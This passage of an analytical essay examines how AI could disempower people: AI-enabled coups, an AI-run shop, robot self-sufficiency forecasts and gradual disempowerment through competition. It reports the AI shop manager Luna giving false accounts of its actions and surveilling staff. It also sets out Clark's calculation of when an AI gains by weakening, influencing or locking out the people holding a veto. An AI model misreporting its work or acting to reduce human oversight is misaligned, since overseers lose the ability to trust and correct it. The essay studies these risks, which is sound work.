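| Any number of people, asked one at a time | 10% accept; 5% of those who refuse report it, which ends the plan | 2% |

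Hiding the purpose of the tasks helps the AI system's plan almost as much as finding more people. The plan is much less likely to succeed if people who refuse also report it, even if only one in twenty does. When people refuse without telling anyone, the AI system just asks the next person on the list.

The calculations assume that people decide independently, but coordination can also change the result. If a union has an even chance of persuading all 100 people to refuse, the chance that they all refuse rises from 0.003% to at least 50%.

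Workers' refusal therefore has force when they are scarce, informed and able to coordinate. Data-centre managers aren't scarce. Timothy Lee mentions technicians in Taiwan's chip industry who know things about their machines that aren't in any textbook. These technicians would be very hard to replace, but they work on chips months before anyone uses them, so they can't know which training run they are helping.

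### When machines replace the people who could refuse

Anyone who tries to seize power today needs many people to help, or at least not to resist. Refusal by soldiers and officials is an important check because they often know what their orders are for and can talk to one another within their organisations. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this check. If AI systems did these people's work, whoever controlled the systems would need very few human supporters.

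Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could insist on AI systems that obey the head of state personally, even when an order is illegal. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model that the government and the army later adopt. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI systems that are much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

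In an AI-enabled coup, the AI systems may do exactly what they are told. A few people gain the control that everyone else loses, so it matters which people steer AI, not only whether people do.

The check would probably weaken in stages. Software can replace an official who reviews files, but only a robot or a drone can replace a soldier at a roadblock. A leader might therefore stop needing the consent of tax inspectors and intelligence analysts but still need the infantry's. Rules on autonomous weapons affect how long leaders will depend on soldiers.

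A leader who seized power this way would also depend on the AI systems. If nobody else could check them, the leader might have handed power to the AI without noticing. The AI systems could refuse to help, too. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train models not to help with coups, which would give the models part of the role that the KGB officers played in 1991. Governments may resist such training. In its dispute with Anthropic, the US Defense Department has already treated the possibility of Claude refusing during an operation as a security risk.

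### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, is a small test of whether an AI system can direct human staff. Andon Labs, a startup, gave $100,000 to Luna, an AI agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, and told it to run a profitable shop. The startup's founders believe AI managers are coming anyway and would rather study them early under close supervision, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna handles hiring, stock and prices, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

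The table combines details from The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?*, Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* and News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

| Matter | What Luna did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the shop | Chose the design, goods and contractors | Signed the lease and helped with permits |
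| Hiring | Interviewed about 20 applicants and chose two | Became the legal employer and guaranteed the pay |
| Time off | Approved every request, even when this left no staff | Let the shop close |
| Lateness | Told late staff not to worry, 27 times | Prompted Luna to look for its own attendance policy |
| Dismissal | Recommended "parting ways" with one worker | Reviewed the recommendation and carried it out |

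The dismissal made headlines in August 2026 as the first time an AI had fired a person. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote. LobsterBlog, which retells a report in TIME, says that Luna first recommended a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after someone at Andon Labs asked a leading question. The worker would almost certainly have stayed if the company had wanted that, so people had practical control of the dismissal even though Luna recommended it.

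The staff had some practical control too. They could get any day off by asking. One of them, Kaia Rivera, told The New York Times, "I have to boss the boss". Luna forgot things, and Rivera had to make up for it.

Success reports that Luna changed the staff handbook after reviewing camera footage of an employee looking at a phone, and that it set women's pay $2 an hour below that of the man it hired. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that Luna gave false accounts of what it had done. Some applicants didn't realise they were talking to an AI. At a café that Andon Labs also set up, an AI agent advertised for a barista, held the interviews and made the offer on its own, according to Fortune (2026).

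After several months, the shop still hadn't made a profit. But people applied to work there, and those who got jobs mostly did what Luna asked. They had a lenient manager, guaranteed pay and a human employer who could step in, so their willingness is weak evidence that people would accept a strict AI manager without those protections. RentAHuman's applicants had far less protection, but most were offering to do only a single task.

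### What would people lose?

A person who takes instructions from an AI system may lose a great deal or very little. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three kinds of loss.

Domination means that someone has illegitimate power over you. A good basketball coach also has power over the players, but it is legitimate because they consent to it and it benefits them. Incapacitation means losing the ability to build a good life, including getting food and shelter and forming relationships. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

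Workers with earpieces could suffer one of these losses without the others. If they earn good wages and can leave, they aren't incapacitated, and perhaps nobody dominates them. But if AI systems decide what everyone builds and why, people are disenfranchised, even if their lives are pleasant. An AI-enabled coup would disenfranchise most people but leave a few with enormous influence, so in Bales's terms it wouldn't disenfranchise humanity as a whole.

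Bales finds that the case for expecting AI to dominate people depends on a fairly narrow range of AI capabilities. If AI systems are too weak, they can't gain power over people. If they are so strong that they have nothing to gain from human labour and nothing to fear from human resistance, they have little reason to control people. They have both the ability and a reason only between these extremes, in what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. AI that can direct events but still needs people to do physical work would be in this zone. Bales accepts that the zone may not exist, since any system able to overpower people might be able to do without them.

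Even within the zone, force may not be the best way to get people to work. Countries often find it cheaper to trade with their neighbours than to conquer them. People who are attacked fight back, and they would have help from their own AI systems. An AI system that needed miners and electricians might therefore do better by paying them, and they might be glad of the work. Bales notes that economic power can still disempower people, but showing this takes a longer argument than showing that force can.

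Whether an AI system would seek control also depends heavily on the scope of its goals. A system whose only goal is to give good advice on a share trade in the next minute has no use for control over civilisation, but one with the goal of making as much money as possible, for ever, might try to get all the work it can out of people and treat even slight interference as a threat. Bales considers the existing arguments that AI will have such far-reaching goals speculative and thinks the question is unsettled.

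### Is a human veto always a cost to an AI?

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that an AI system could have a reason to weaken human control even if its goals were harmless. Almost any goal takes time to achieve, and people might switch the system off or change its goal before it finishes. Let X be how much of its goal the system expects to achieve if nobody intervenes, v the chance that someone does, and L the loss if that happens. The system then expects to achieve X − vL, so it benefits from a smaller v whatever its goal is.

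If X = 100, v = 10% and L = 50 (invented numbers), the veto lowers the system's expected value by 5 points, to 95. Clark considers four responses: the system can accept the reduction, make itself so useful that people don't want to stop it, influence the people who might stop it, or remove them.

A system that still needs human labour would do much worse if it removed humanity. Suppose people supply the power, repairs and hardware behind 60 of the 100 points. Without them, the system would achieve at most 40, compared with 95 if it accepted the veto. This is a good reason to think that dependence on human labour protects people from extinction.

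This dependence gives much less protection to the people who hold the veto. Millions of people keep the machines running, but only a few managers, executives and regulators can order a stop, and the system would lose very little of its physical support if it locked those few out. It could also try to influence them. Suppose the system loses 0.5 points by trying to halve v, succeeds half the time, and has a 1% chance of provoking an intervention that would lose it 60 points. On average, it gains 0.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 − 0.01 × (60 − 5) = 0.2 points. If the chance of provoking an intervention is 2%, it loses 0.35 points. Whether the system gains from trying to influence people therefore depends heavily on how likely they are to notice.

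The argument holds "whatever the goal" only if, as Clark assumes, the AI system sees no benefit in being corrected. Suppose instead that half of all interventions would lose it 50 points, while the other half would catch a mistake and save it 60. The veto is then worth 0.1 × (0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 50) = 0.5 points to the system, so it has a reason to keep the veto. Clark accepts this, and also that the argument shows the direction of an incentive but not that it is strong enough to affect behaviour. A system that people already trust loses so little to the veto that accepting it may be the best choice.

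Nobody has established that today's AI systems have fixed goals that they protect from interference. Luna couldn't keep track of an attendance policy for a few months, so it seems unlikely to have such a goal. More capable systems might, or developers might train them to value correction.

Clark also distinguishes two reasons why people might stop using their veto. They may have accurate information about the AI system and judge that it deserves trust, or the system may have distorted the information they rely on. Clark calls the second case capture, and adds that people who can no longer evaluate what an AI system does can't give it informed trust, even if it has never deceived them. The vice-president in the data-centre case is already close to being unable to evaluate what the system does.

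## When might AI no longer need human hands?

Forecasts range from a few years to never. AI systems would no longer need human hands once they had enough machinery of their own to keep multiplying if every human died. Until then, killing everyone would also shut them down. Ajeya Cotra, who defined this milestone of self-sufficiency in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, thinks AI will more likely than not reach it within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of that even within twenty.

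### What the machines would have to do

To keep running, the AI systems would have to operate power stations and repair or replace everything that wears out, including the robots that do the repairs. To multiply, they could at first make their software more efficient and run more copies on the same chips, but eventually they would need more chips. They would then have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits onto the wafers, and build data centers and power supplies for the finished chips. They would also have to make the robots that do this work, and the machines that make the robots.

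The AI systems would also have to handle surprises, such as a mine running out, their own factories heating or polluting the surroundings, or a solar storm damaging the grid. Nobody could write instructions for every such event in advance, so Cotra expects the systems would need to discover new science and invent new technology.

Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as capability. If people still built and maintained the power stations, and then all died, an AI system capable of all this might not manage to build enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because the industry is lightly regulated and keen to automate itself. This is more convincing for AI companies than for mines and electricity grids, whose owners replace equipment slowly. Cotra answers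 that AI companies could take over slow parts of the supply chain themselves.

She also expects a period when nobody can tell whether AI is self-sufficient. Robots would do most of the work and people would do odd jobs throughout the supply chain, but it wouldn't be clear whether those people could be replaced. The only full test would be to remove everyone. A chip factory could try running for a month without staff, but that wouldn't reveal a fault that occurs once in five years, or show whether its suppliers could also run without staff.

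### Ten years or fifty?

In their 2026 exchange, Cotra and Lee agreed on what self-sufficiency would require but disagreed widely about when it would come. Cotra thinks it could happen within five years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee has learned from reporting on robots that physical technology takes longer than people expect. Six years earlier, he watched Starship's small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though the hardware needed no breakthrough. Cotra puts more weight on AI itself. She told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI will probably beat the best human experts at every computer-based task in the early 2030s. She thinks such systems could be doing all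 the work of making more AI a year or two later.

They also disagree about what holds robots back. Lee thinks today's robot bodies aren't good enough, especially the hands, because picking something up without crushing it takes fine control and a good sense of touch. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers don't have sensors that could record the touch signals a robot would have to learn from. Cotra suspects that robots' brains are a bigger problem than their bodies.

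Later evidence mostly supports Cotra on this point. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* reports that the best robot hands now match or surpass human dexterity. The Chinese company AgiLink has launched a hand that it says can sense touch over its whole surface, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026). In a Reuters investigation, carried in Khaleej Times' *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), executives and researchers said Chinese humanoids lack the intelligence for general work. At one training centre, a novice trainer may get one usable movement in 300 attempts.

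A clever enough controller may not need an excellent hand. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that amputees have farmed and welded using hooks with two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people had fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs.

But a problem of intelligence can still take years to solve. TV Azteca's *Hacen Kung-fu pero fallan en las fábricas* (2026) cites industry estimates that robots need about 100 million hours of good training data and have about 500,000. If the supply doubled every year, closing that gap would take seven to eight years. Cotra's forecast assumes that future AI systems will learn from much less data.

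Lee's argument about durability is stronger. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals. A robot isn't worth buying if it has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out. Hindustan Times also treats reliability as a main obstacle, since doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years in a dusty factory.

Durability also affects how many robots the world has to build. Keeping 100 million at work takes 100 million new ones a year if each lasts one year, but 5 million if each lasts twenty. If output doubled every year, raising it from 5 million to 100 million would take more than four years. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour. At 20% of human speed, which TV Azteca gives as the current figure for humanoids, the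 robot would have to last 30 weeks to cover its price.

Another obstacle is the unwritten knowledge of chip technicians. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, it could take decades to restart the world's chip factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that very capable systems could also work it out from textbooks and experiments.

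Experiments may be slow, because an advanced chip typically takes around three months to make. Training looks more promising, because an AI system directing technicians' work could record much of what they know while they still work there.

Whether companies replace human workers depends on profit. Lee questioned how much faster a chip factory would run without people, since he presumed most routine tasks there are already automated. Clara Collier, who moderated the exchange, pointed out that a shortage of trained workers makes it hard to build new factories in America. Cotra added that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee accepted that people would therefore try to automate the work. The incentive to automate is weaker for the thousands of minor components that chip factories also need, but Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle those.

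Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number as it falls. She thinks a few thousand people, working alongside millions of robots, might eventually be enough. Lee expects the number to stay far higher, because he thinks companies will automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest.

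The number of people needed matters because a small group is easier to coerce or bribe. Paying 10,000 people $1 million each a year would cost $10 billion, while paying 10 million people the same amount would cost $10 trillion, roughly a third of what the United States produces in a year.

Cotra also thinks AI might become self-sufficient without many robots. Superintelligent systems could direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that clever enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades. He compares the task to building a real bird, with its energy efficiency and ability to land on a branch, which engineers still can't do, even though they can build airliners. Forecasters have no production figures to extrapolate here, so their estimates depend almost entirely on how quickly they think superintelligent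 systems could invent new technology. AI's recent successes in mathematics are only weak evidence that such invention would be fast, because proofs don't require laboratory work.

### How long would it take to build 100 million robots?

Lee mentions 100 million to a billion robots as the scale needed to replace human workers. An industry that makes 10,000 robots a year would have to grow 10,000-fold to make 100 million a year. That would take about 13 years if output doubled annually (log₂ 10,000), or about 8 years if it tripled (log₃ 10,000).

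*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) projects more than 50,000 for 2026. Starting from 50,000 a year, production would reach 100 million a year in about 11 years if it doubled annually, or about 7 if it tripled.

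Estimates of humanoid robot shipments vary widely. Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 worldwide in the first half of 2026, while 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports a Chinese industry body's figure of more than 40,000 from China alone. The two organizations may define "humanoid" differently, since some models have two arms but roll on wheels. If shipments double every year, a twofold difference between estimates changes the date when shipments reach a given level by only one year.

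It matters much more whether the growth will last, and that depends on why people are buying the robots. Xataka's *Imaginábamos a los robots humanoides trabajando en fábricas* (2026) breaks down the shipments for the first half of 2026:

| Use | Share of humanoid shipments |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and performances | 33.6% |
| Data generation and research | 27% |
| Services and guiding visitors | 19% |
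| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
| Warehousing and logistics | 4.9% |

Fewer than one in five of the humanoid robots, about 3,900, went to factories and warehouses, and most of those were probably being tested. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that such uses were still at the proof-of-concept stage in the third quarter. By comparison, factories use five million robots of all kinds, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). Chinese state bodies also bought many of the humanoids. The current trend is therefore weak evidence of demand for robot workers, and Denain and Rivière themselves call it anomalous.

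Denain and Rivière also estimate how fast humanoid production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts would be reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Current production of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if all of them were used for that purpose. Allowing for both limits, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

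If output then doubled every year, it would reach 100 million a year in 2034 starting from the top of the plausible range, or around the start of 2037 starting from the bottom of the clearly achievable range. Cotra's ten years end in early 2036, so her forecast is compatible with what factories can do, but only if useful robots arrive within the next few years. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion good robots, which isn't very different. They mostly disagree about when the prototype will exist.

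Trade restrictions could slow the spread of humanoid robots. Chinese companies made about 95% of the humanoids shipped in 2025, and in July 2026 the US government banned imports of new Chinese models, according to Khaleej Times. Better hands could also slow production. Denain and Rivière note that the hands of Tesla's Optimus robot have about 50 actuators each, and that if many companies copied this design, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers.

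### When robots build robots

Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories. Alex Gajewski, who co-founded the robotics company Pantograph, expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others of its kind, Hindustan Times reports. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports that Tesla and the robot maker Figure plan to use robots on their production lines.

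Robots that only assembled other robots wouldn't speed up production much. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need only 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them, so labour doesn't limit output. Robots would make a bigger difference if they also built factories and made reducers, and the largest gains would come once they could do every step.

Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for the rapid industrial growth that AI and robots might bring about. In its account, AI first directs human labour, and fully autonomous factories follow, in which robots collectively make more robots. Forethought estimates that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. In 2022, American manufacturers produced goods worth about half of their physical capital, so they could in theory have replaced it all in two years. Better management by AI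 might cut that to a year or less.

Binder gets a similar answer from US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. If machines did all the work and most output went into building more machines, physical production would double roughly every year. If only half were reinvested, doubling would take 20 months. But the first doubling of the whole economy would take several years, because there are few autonomous robots today and few tools for making them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double. That Binder and Forethought agree supports the one-year figure, but both start from American production data and assume that AI can do all the work.

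Growth could also speed up. *The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster* estimates that changing production methods could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. Forethought expects robots to become cheaper to make as their number grows, so that their growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in number. If it doubles after every three, and the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on. The number of robots then grows 10,000-fold in less than six years, instead of the 13 years it would take at a constant growth rate. If the growth rate doubles after every five doublings, this takes about eight years, and if it doubles after each one, about two.

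Factories like today's couldn't sustain these figures for long, since even one built quickly takes six months. Forethought therefore bases its upper limit on biology. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so machines with some ability to follow complex instructions might also double in days or weeks. This would happen in the nanotechnology phase, when very small machines build a wide range of structures. Davidson and MacAskill call this atomically precise manufacturing in *When will AI transform the physical world?*. Nobody has built such machines, and the fast reproduction of living things is only weak evidence that engineers could make machines that reproduce quickly and also build chips and power stations.

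Rapid growth also doesn't require self-sufficiency. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do that one. Lee's prediction that people will keep doing the last 1% to 5% of the work is therefore compatible with an industrial explosion, though the larger economy would still stop if people stopped working.

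### What refusal would be worth

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures automation by how much output a sector would lose if nobody could work in it. Farming would still lose 100%, since tractors don't plough fields on their own. Adequacy, the first of three milestones, is the point where machines alone can produce anything. At parity, removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the people. At supremacy, removing the people would increase output. Chess has reached supremacy, because a person teamed with a computer can only match it by deferring to it on every move.

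Cotra applies these thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI. She thinks research is close to adequacy and may have reached it already. Nobody would know, because no company would hand over its research to agents that could barely do it. She expects research to reach parity a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would learn physical skills quickly, so production would depend mainly on making and installing enough robots.

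For physical work, the production thresholds determine what people could achieve by refusing:

| AI production | If everyone stopped working | What a general refusal could do |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | Production stops, and the existing machines eventually fail | End the AI systems' operation |
| Adequacy | Production continues, but far more slowly | Shrink the AI population |
| Parity | Production falls, but by less than if the AI systems stopped | Impose a cost, perhaps a large one |
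| Supremacy | Production rises | Nothing |

Adequacy can fall short of self-sufficiency, since machines might make new chips more slowly than old ones fail. Suppose 100 million chips are running, each lasts five years, and factories make 50 million a year. If everyone stopped working and output fell by 90%, to 5 million a year, the number of running chips would shrink towards 25 million. AI systems with a goal of growing would still have a strong reason to keep people willing to work.

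At parity, people would still have some bargaining power. Losing their work might cut output by 60%, while losing the AI systems' work might cut it by 90%. The two losses can total more than 100% because each side makes the other more productive. But people would have more to lose if both sides threatened to stop working.

These thresholds describe what would happen if everyone refused to work at once. A smaller group would lose its power earlier if others could replace it. Governments could still cut off electricity or chips after people's labour stopped mattering, if they could enforce the order. Cotra expects that by the time AI production reaches supremacy, every country will rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to. An order to cut off electricity would then work only if the machines enforcing it obeyed.

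## Could competition take control from people even if every AI obeyed?

Competition could take control from most people even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Whether it could take control from everyone is less clear, because the owners would be people too. Obedient machines would carry out an order to cut off a data centre's electricity, but a government that expected to fall behind its rivals might never give that order.

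*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them step by step, without anyone seizing power. Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats this as the default outcome even if developers learn to make AI do what its users want. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the work on AI-enabled coups, disagrees. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by disobedient AI is about ten times more likely than all humans becoming powerless while AI remains obedient.

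### Why economies and states serve people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies and states mostly produce things that people want. People can influence them deliberately by voting, choosing what to buy, striking and boycotting. People also have influence without trying to use it, because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

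AI that works better and more cheaply than people would first weaken the implicit support. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or keep them healthy. The explicit controls would then weaken too. A strike does an employer little harm if AI can do the strikers' work, and people without wages have less to spend, so firms care less about what they buy. Elections could continue, but legislators might rely on AI to draft laws and even to find out what the existing law is. If a government then ignored an election result, police and soldiers could no longer hinder it by refusing to help, because machines would be doing their work.

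Pressure in one system can spread to the others. Companies that profit from AI can lobby for rules that favour it and pay for advertising that makes it popular, much as tobacco companies influenced law and public attitudes for decades. Using one system to repair another can also backfire. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a basic income. People can afford to buy things again, but they now rely for their living on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

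Culture has had a similar safeguard, since ideas have always needed people to pass them on. An ideology that ruined its followers' communities tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a minor example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. News stories and online posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

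This could happen even if every AI obeyed, because each system can do what its own firm or ministry wants while society as a whole drifts away from what people want. The argument assumes that AI will outperform people at nearly all work, so that displaced workers can't move to other jobs as they did after earlier inventions. It also assumes that anyone who keeps people involved will lose out to competitors, and that those who see the problem won't agree on a remedy.

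### What oil states show

The evidence that governments neglect people they don't need is mostly historical. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments needed educated workers, invested in schools, and gave way to democracy within two generations. They also cite rentier states, which depend less on taxing their citizens because they live on income such as oil revenue.

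*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, makes the same comparison. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Those two governments spend heavily on public jobs and services but give citizens little say. They suit this argument better than Venezuela does because they show that people can live comfortably and still have very little influence.

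Statistical studies disagree about whether oil causes this. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found no such effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Rich democracies would also have established institutions when AI began to replace their workers, so Norway may be a better guide to their future than Saudi Arabia.

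But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and staff its army. Every oil state has needed human labour, so none shows what would happen in the case Kulveit and colleagues worry about most, where a state can do without it.

The Gulf states also show that being needed isn't enough to give people power. In Qatar, foreigners make up almost nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, yet they have far less influence than citizens. Employers can easily replace one foreign worker with another, and the workers can't vote, so their labour gives them little more leverage than the replaceable data-centre manager.

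### Two firms, one of which checks its decisions

Suppose two firms start at the same size. One has people check its AI systems' decisions and grows 10% a year. The other leaves its AI systems' decisions unchecked and grows 20% a year. After twenty years, the checked firm is 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 times its original size, and the unchecked firm is 1.2²⁰ ≈ 38.3 times its original size. The checked firm now makes up 6.7/(6.7 + 38.3), or about 15%, of their combined size.

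Nobody at the checked firm gave up any control, and the firm has grown almost sevenfold. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment, in which people may get richer but direct a shrinking share of what happens. Absolute disempowerment would mean people struggled to get necessities, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows. Each firm starts at a size of 1.

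| What happens over twenty years | Size of first firm | Size of second firm | First firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First firm checks and grows 10%; second doesn't and grows 20% | 6.7 | 38.3 | 15% |
| A law makes both firms check | 6.7 | 6.7 | 50% |
| Better tools make checking cheap, so the first firm grows 19% | 32.4 | 38.3 | 46% |
| Two unchecked errors each halve the second firm | 6.7 | 9.6 | 41% |
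| Three unchecked errors each halve the second firm | 6.7 | 4.8 | 58% |

A law that binds both firms removes the competitive pressure between them but slows their growth. Their combined size after twenty years is 13.5, compared with 45.1 without the law. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a rule sacrifices, the harder companies will try to get around it. The law also does not apply to firms abroad. If a third firm starts at the same size in another country and grows 20% a year, the two regulated firms' share of the total falls from 67% to 26% over the same twenty years.

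The unchecked firm's errors can keep it from outgrowing the checked firm, but only if they are frequent and costly enough. In this example, the unchecked firm has to lose half its value about once every eight years for the two to grow at the same long-run rate. If its errors mostly harm outsiders, its growth may not slow at all.

Even if some unchecked firms go bankrupt, the rest may together outgrow the checked firms when there are many of each. Suppose there are 100 firms of each kind, and 5% of the remaining unchecked firms collapse every year. After twenty years, only about 36 unchecked firms survive, but together they are twice as large as all 100 checked firms. The collapse rate would have to exceed 8.3% a year for the checked firms to be larger in total.

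In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) extends the selection argument by claiming that rivals adopt whichever AI agents are most effective, and that those agents tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. The two-firm example doesn't require such agents, because the unchecked firm's AI systems may be perfectly loyal to its owners. But the example therefore shows only that competition can remove checking. It doesn't show that the owners lose control, because a firm they don't check may still be doing what they want.

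### Would it be enough to own the machines?

Davidson's main reply is that people would stop earning wages but still decide how to spend the economy's income. An owner can compete by telling AI systems to make as much money as possible, without checking their work, and then keep the profits. If AI systems aren't paid, all income goes to people who own capital. Even if they are paid, copies of the same system will compete for work until their pay barely covers the cost of running them, which leaves them nothing to save. Governments could also tax whatever they earned.

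This reply is fairly convincing for people as a whole but much less so for most individuals. The poorer half of American households owns about 2.5% of household wealth, according to Federal Reserve figures. If wages disappeared and nothing else changed, those households would lose most of their income. Davidson accepts that economic power would become much more concentrated. So most people could lose practical control even if a few people kept all of it.

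In a reply to Davidson's post, Kulveit argued that ownership would become less secure. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them. A co-author pointed out that a worker who loses all their savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely off investments can't. People would therefore depend more on the state at a time when it needed them less.

Owners may also miss out on the growth. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which had wealth and political connections at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. AI advisers would make it easier to move money into growing industries, but only for people who are allowed to invest in them. The co-author's example was that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in companies such as Anthropic. Anyone can now buy Anthropic's shares on the stock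 market, but the gains from its growth before November 2026 went to the people who owned it then.

Not everyone thinks such a decline would be bad. Matthew Barnett, in a comment on Kulveit's announcement of the paper, noted that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and that few people regret the aristocracy's decline. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, who gradually built a society in which the aristocrats' descendants could vote and work like everyone else. If people's work is worthless and the state doesn't need them, they have less reason to expect similar treatment.

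### Whom would the obedient AI obey?

Davidson also expects AI advisers to protect people's influence. If developers can make AI truthful and loyal, presidents and company heads can ask it whether they are about to lose control, and they will want to know. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so Davidson thinks the people in charge could agree to stop a ruinous competition.

Kulveit replies that a few dozen people don't really control large organisations, and that the person at the top is often more like the organisation's servant. So even obedient AI creates a dilemma for governments. If a government's AI systems obey the president personally, the country moves towards dictatorship. If they serve the state as an institution, no particular person directs them, and officials may end up approving whatever the systems propose.

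Kulveit draws a comparison with the British monarchy, where tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name but the king no longer decides how to use it. Another commenter objected that kings lost their power in a way that was more like a violent takeover than a slow, quiet drift. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and James II was deposed, after they tried to overrule their parliaments or assemblies.

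Both descriptions fit part of the history. The monarchy's decisive losses of power were violent, but its remaining powers then faded without a fight. Since 1708, no British monarch has refused to approve a bill passed by Parliament, though the formal right still exists. The comparison supports the claim that formal control can outlast practical control for centuries. It is weaker evidence that powerful people will lose practical control without noticing, because the kings who suffered the decisive losses noticed and fought back.

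Davidson asks why officials wouldn't also notice and change the AI systems' instructions. One possible reason is that AI advisers might obey without being candid. Customers may prefer AI that flatters them, and companies may sell it, so a politician could get the adviser they asked for and never hear an unwelcome warning. Leaders already appoint bad advisers when good ones are available. Davidson finds this scenario more plausible than he had expected but still unlikely. Employers and governments have strong reasons to want accurate answers, and accuracy on questions they can check might carry over to questions they can't.

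Knowing about the danger might not be enough to stop it either. A co-author of the paper notes that rivals who would all gain from cooperating can still fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Some leaders might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for handing everything to AI afterwards. In September 2026, the heads of the main American AI companies publicly supported coordination but couldn't arrange it, which suggests that agreement isn't easy even among a few leaders.

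### Can speed reverse who is in control?

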